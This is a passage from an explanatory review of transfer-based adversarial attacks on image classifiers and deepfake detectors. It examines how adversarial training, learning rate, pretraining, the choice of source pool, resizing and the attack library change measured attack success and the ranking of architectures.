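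Against standard sources, adversarial training helped seven of the eight designs. The exception was EfficientNetV2-L, although its adversarially trained version started 18 points lower and lost less accuracy under attack. Against adversarially trained sources, the standard version of every design classified more pictures correctly than the adversarially trained version.

Training also changed the ranking of the designs. Standard ResNet-152 lost 48 percentage points of accuracy under attacks from standard sources, the third-largest loss of the eight. Its adversarially trained version lost 14 points, the smallest loss, and the second smallest as a share of clean accuracy. Accuracy under these attacks ranged from 17.9% to 51.5% for the standard targets and from 42.4% to 53.2% for the adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained MobileNetV3-Large, with 5.5 million parameters, did better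 than standard NASNet-Large, with 88.9 million.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the team trained the adversarial versions itself but not the standard ones, so other details of training may differ. Still, the reversal between the two kinds of source shows that adversarial training doesn't give general protection against transfer. A white-box PGD attack on the adversarially trained ResNet-152 reduced its accuracy to 8.8% with a budget of just 5/255. The network resisted attacks along directions computed on standard networks but remained vulnerable in other directions. Maho and colleagues' ResNet-50 was the only very robust network in their pool, so it may have ranked as the hardest target partly because it was never attacked from a source trained the same way.

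*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) gives another example of training outweighing a shared design. Attacks usually transfer best within a family, but the transformer Swin-B misclassified 41.2% of the attack images made with a standard ResNet-50, while two adversarially trained ResNet-50s misclassified only 37.4% and 34.0%. These rates include errors that the targets make without any attack, so the effect of the attack on the two ResNets was smaller still.

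### Learning rate and pretraining

Ordinary training settings can matter almost as much. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates. The transferred attack used a budget of 8/255 and ten sources of various designs, all trained with default settings. The study also ran a query attack with 500 queries.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transferred attack | Accuracy under query attack |
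|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

The same architecture went from resisting no transferred attacks to resisting almost half of them, while its resistance to query attacks halved. On ImageNet, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transferred attack from 11% to 20% but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 47%.

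Less weight decay also helped against transferred attacks, though not as much. Demontis and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger regularisation usually made a target more resistant. Gradient alignment explains the gain better than the target's reduced smoothness, to which *Tuning for Two Adversaries* partly attributes it. By that paper's own formula, less smoothness (higher curvature) raises the upper limit on transfer. With a source trained at the default learning rate, the median cosine between source and target gradients fell from about 0.25 to near zero as the target's learning rate fell. The target became less like the sources, so an attacker who also trained sources at low learning rates might recover some of the lost success.

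Pretraining can have the opposite effect and make a target more like the attacker's sources. Many classifiers are made by fine-tuning a public network that was pretrained on a large dataset. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) computed attacks on the public network alone, without knowledge of the fine-tuning. These attacks were nearly as effective as white-box attacks on the finished classifier, and better than almost all attacks computed on fine-tuned substitutes. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), which gives a longer account of the work, reports more than 20,000 transfer comparisons. A target built on a popular public network may be easy to fool because the attacker can download its starting weights.

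*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) suggests that the effect depends on how much the target gains from pretraining. Under attacks from pretrained sources, pretrained classifiers of eye images and chest X-rays did worse than randomly initialised ones. On tissue slides, where pretraining hadn't improved accuracy, the randomly initialised classifiers did worse. All three results held whether or not the source and target had the same architecture.

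Mamede and colleagues separated these influences in their 60 deepfake detectors, which combine six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. Pretraining used either ImageNet or a face-recognition task. For each property, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that didn't, holding the other relevant properties fixed. One attack was AutoAttack, a standard collection of several methods, and the other a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that had to survive small rotations, shifts and noise. Sharing a property raised the transfer success rate by the following number of percentage points:

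| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | Carlini and Wagner variant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences were statistically significant. Architecture mattered most under AutoAttack, but pretraining and training data mattered more under the other attack, so conclusions drawn from only one attack would be wrong for the other. Mamede and colleagues trained each detector once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

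### Relatives in the source pool

A target's average fooling rate also depends on how many of the sources resemble it. Suppose ten sources attack each of two targets, A and B. Sources that resemble a target fool it on 60% of pictures, while unrelated sources fool A on 10% and B on 20%.

| Target | Related sources | Unrelated sources | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 35% |
| B | 1 | 9 | 24% |

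A looks more vulnerable even though it resists attacks from unrelated sources better and attacks from related sources equally well. With one related source and nine unrelated ones, its mean would be 15%.

The ranking in *Defense That Attacks* depends on which sources are included. Averaged over the four standard sources, standard EfficientNetV2-L kept 51.5% accuracy and ViT-B/16 kept 47.8%. One of those sources was ViT-Tiny, a close relative of ViT-B/16. Without ViT-Tiny, EfficientNetV2-L averages 48.9% and ViT-B/16 averages 52.4%, so the ViT becomes the harder target. It remains ahead if EfficientNet-B0, a relative of EfficientNetV2-L, is also left out.

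Changing the training of a single source can also reorder the targets. Jiang and Chen attacked Swin-B and ViT-B from ResNet-50 networks that differed in the budget of their adversarial training. The rates are errors over all 500 pictures:

| Source's training budget | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 41.2% | 34.4% |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 91.8% |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 87.8% |
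| 4/255 | 62.2% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 62.6% |

ViT-B was easier to fool than the other target with every source except the standard one, for which it was harder. In a larger test with 1,000 pictures and four targets, a ViT was the hardest to fool when the source was a standard ResNet-50, but the second easiest, after Inception-v3, when the ResNet-50 was adversarially trained. The resistance of transformers to convolutional sources, which many studies report, may therefore apply mainly to sources with standard training.

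*Defense That Attacks* partly supports this. Standard ViT-B/16 did at least as well as EfficientNetV2-L against all three standard convolutional sources, but 8 to 9 points worse against the adversarially trained versions of those sources. It still did better than most of the other standard targets, so adversarially training the sources didn't remove its whole advantage.

Excluding sources related to the target can greatly reduce the success rate when the attacker has many sources. When Mamede and colleagues took the best source for each picture, AutoAttack's average success rate was 91.9% with all the other detectors available as sources. It fell to 29.7% when they excluded sources that had the same architecture as the target or had trained on all of the target's manipulated images. Under the Carlini and Wagner variant, the same exclusion lowered the rate only from 90.0% to 62.6%. Part of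 each fall comes from having fewer sources to choose from.

### Resizing and the scale of the change

Different networks take pictures of different sizes, so a study may have to resize an adversarial picture before giving it to the target. Resizing blends neighbouring pixel values and can erase the attack's changes if their pattern is fine. Suppose an attack changes four neighbouring values by +8, −8, +8 and −8, and the target's software halves the picture's width by averaging pairs. The changes in each pair average to zero, so they disappear. A coarser pattern of +8, +8, −8 and −8 survives as +8 and −8.

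Su and colleagues found that resizing alone could greatly reduce transfer. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), enlarging pictures from 330 to 331 pixels on each side made attacks largely ineffective. The effect was smaller in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), where restoring each target's usual resizing and cropping raised average accuracy under iterative FGSM from 86.16% to 87.79%, removing about one error in eight. Studies that feed adversarial pictures directly into the target therefore tend to overstate its vulnerability in normal use.

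A target may look resistant in a ranking because its input size differs from the sources'. A different input size doesn't always have this effect. In Jiang and Chen's tests, Inception-v3 was the easiest target to fool from both kinds of ResNet-50, although it took pictures of 299 by 299 pixels and the other three targets took 224 by 224. An attacker who knows how the target resizes pictures can also adjust for the resizing. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) describes a way to infer the input resolution of commercial models that process both pictures and text, and uses it to design attacks for one specific model.

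Differences in software can have a similar effect. *Defense That Attacks* found that some TensorFlow networks first rescale pixel values from 0–255 to between −1 and 1. A change of 1 on the smaller scale equals almost 128 on the larger one, so the same nominal budget could allow a far stronger attack on one architecture family than on another. The team added a rescaling layer to the networks that lacked one so that all used the same scale.

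The choice of attack library can change the measured success rate. Jiang and Chen used two public libraries to run nominally the same attack, a version of iterative FGSM with momentum, from the same adversarially trained ResNet-50 against Swin-B. The success rate was 68.6% with one library and 42.2% with the other, because the libraries have different defaults for the number of steps, the step size and image preprocessing. This 26-point gap is larger than many of the differences between architectures in published rankings.
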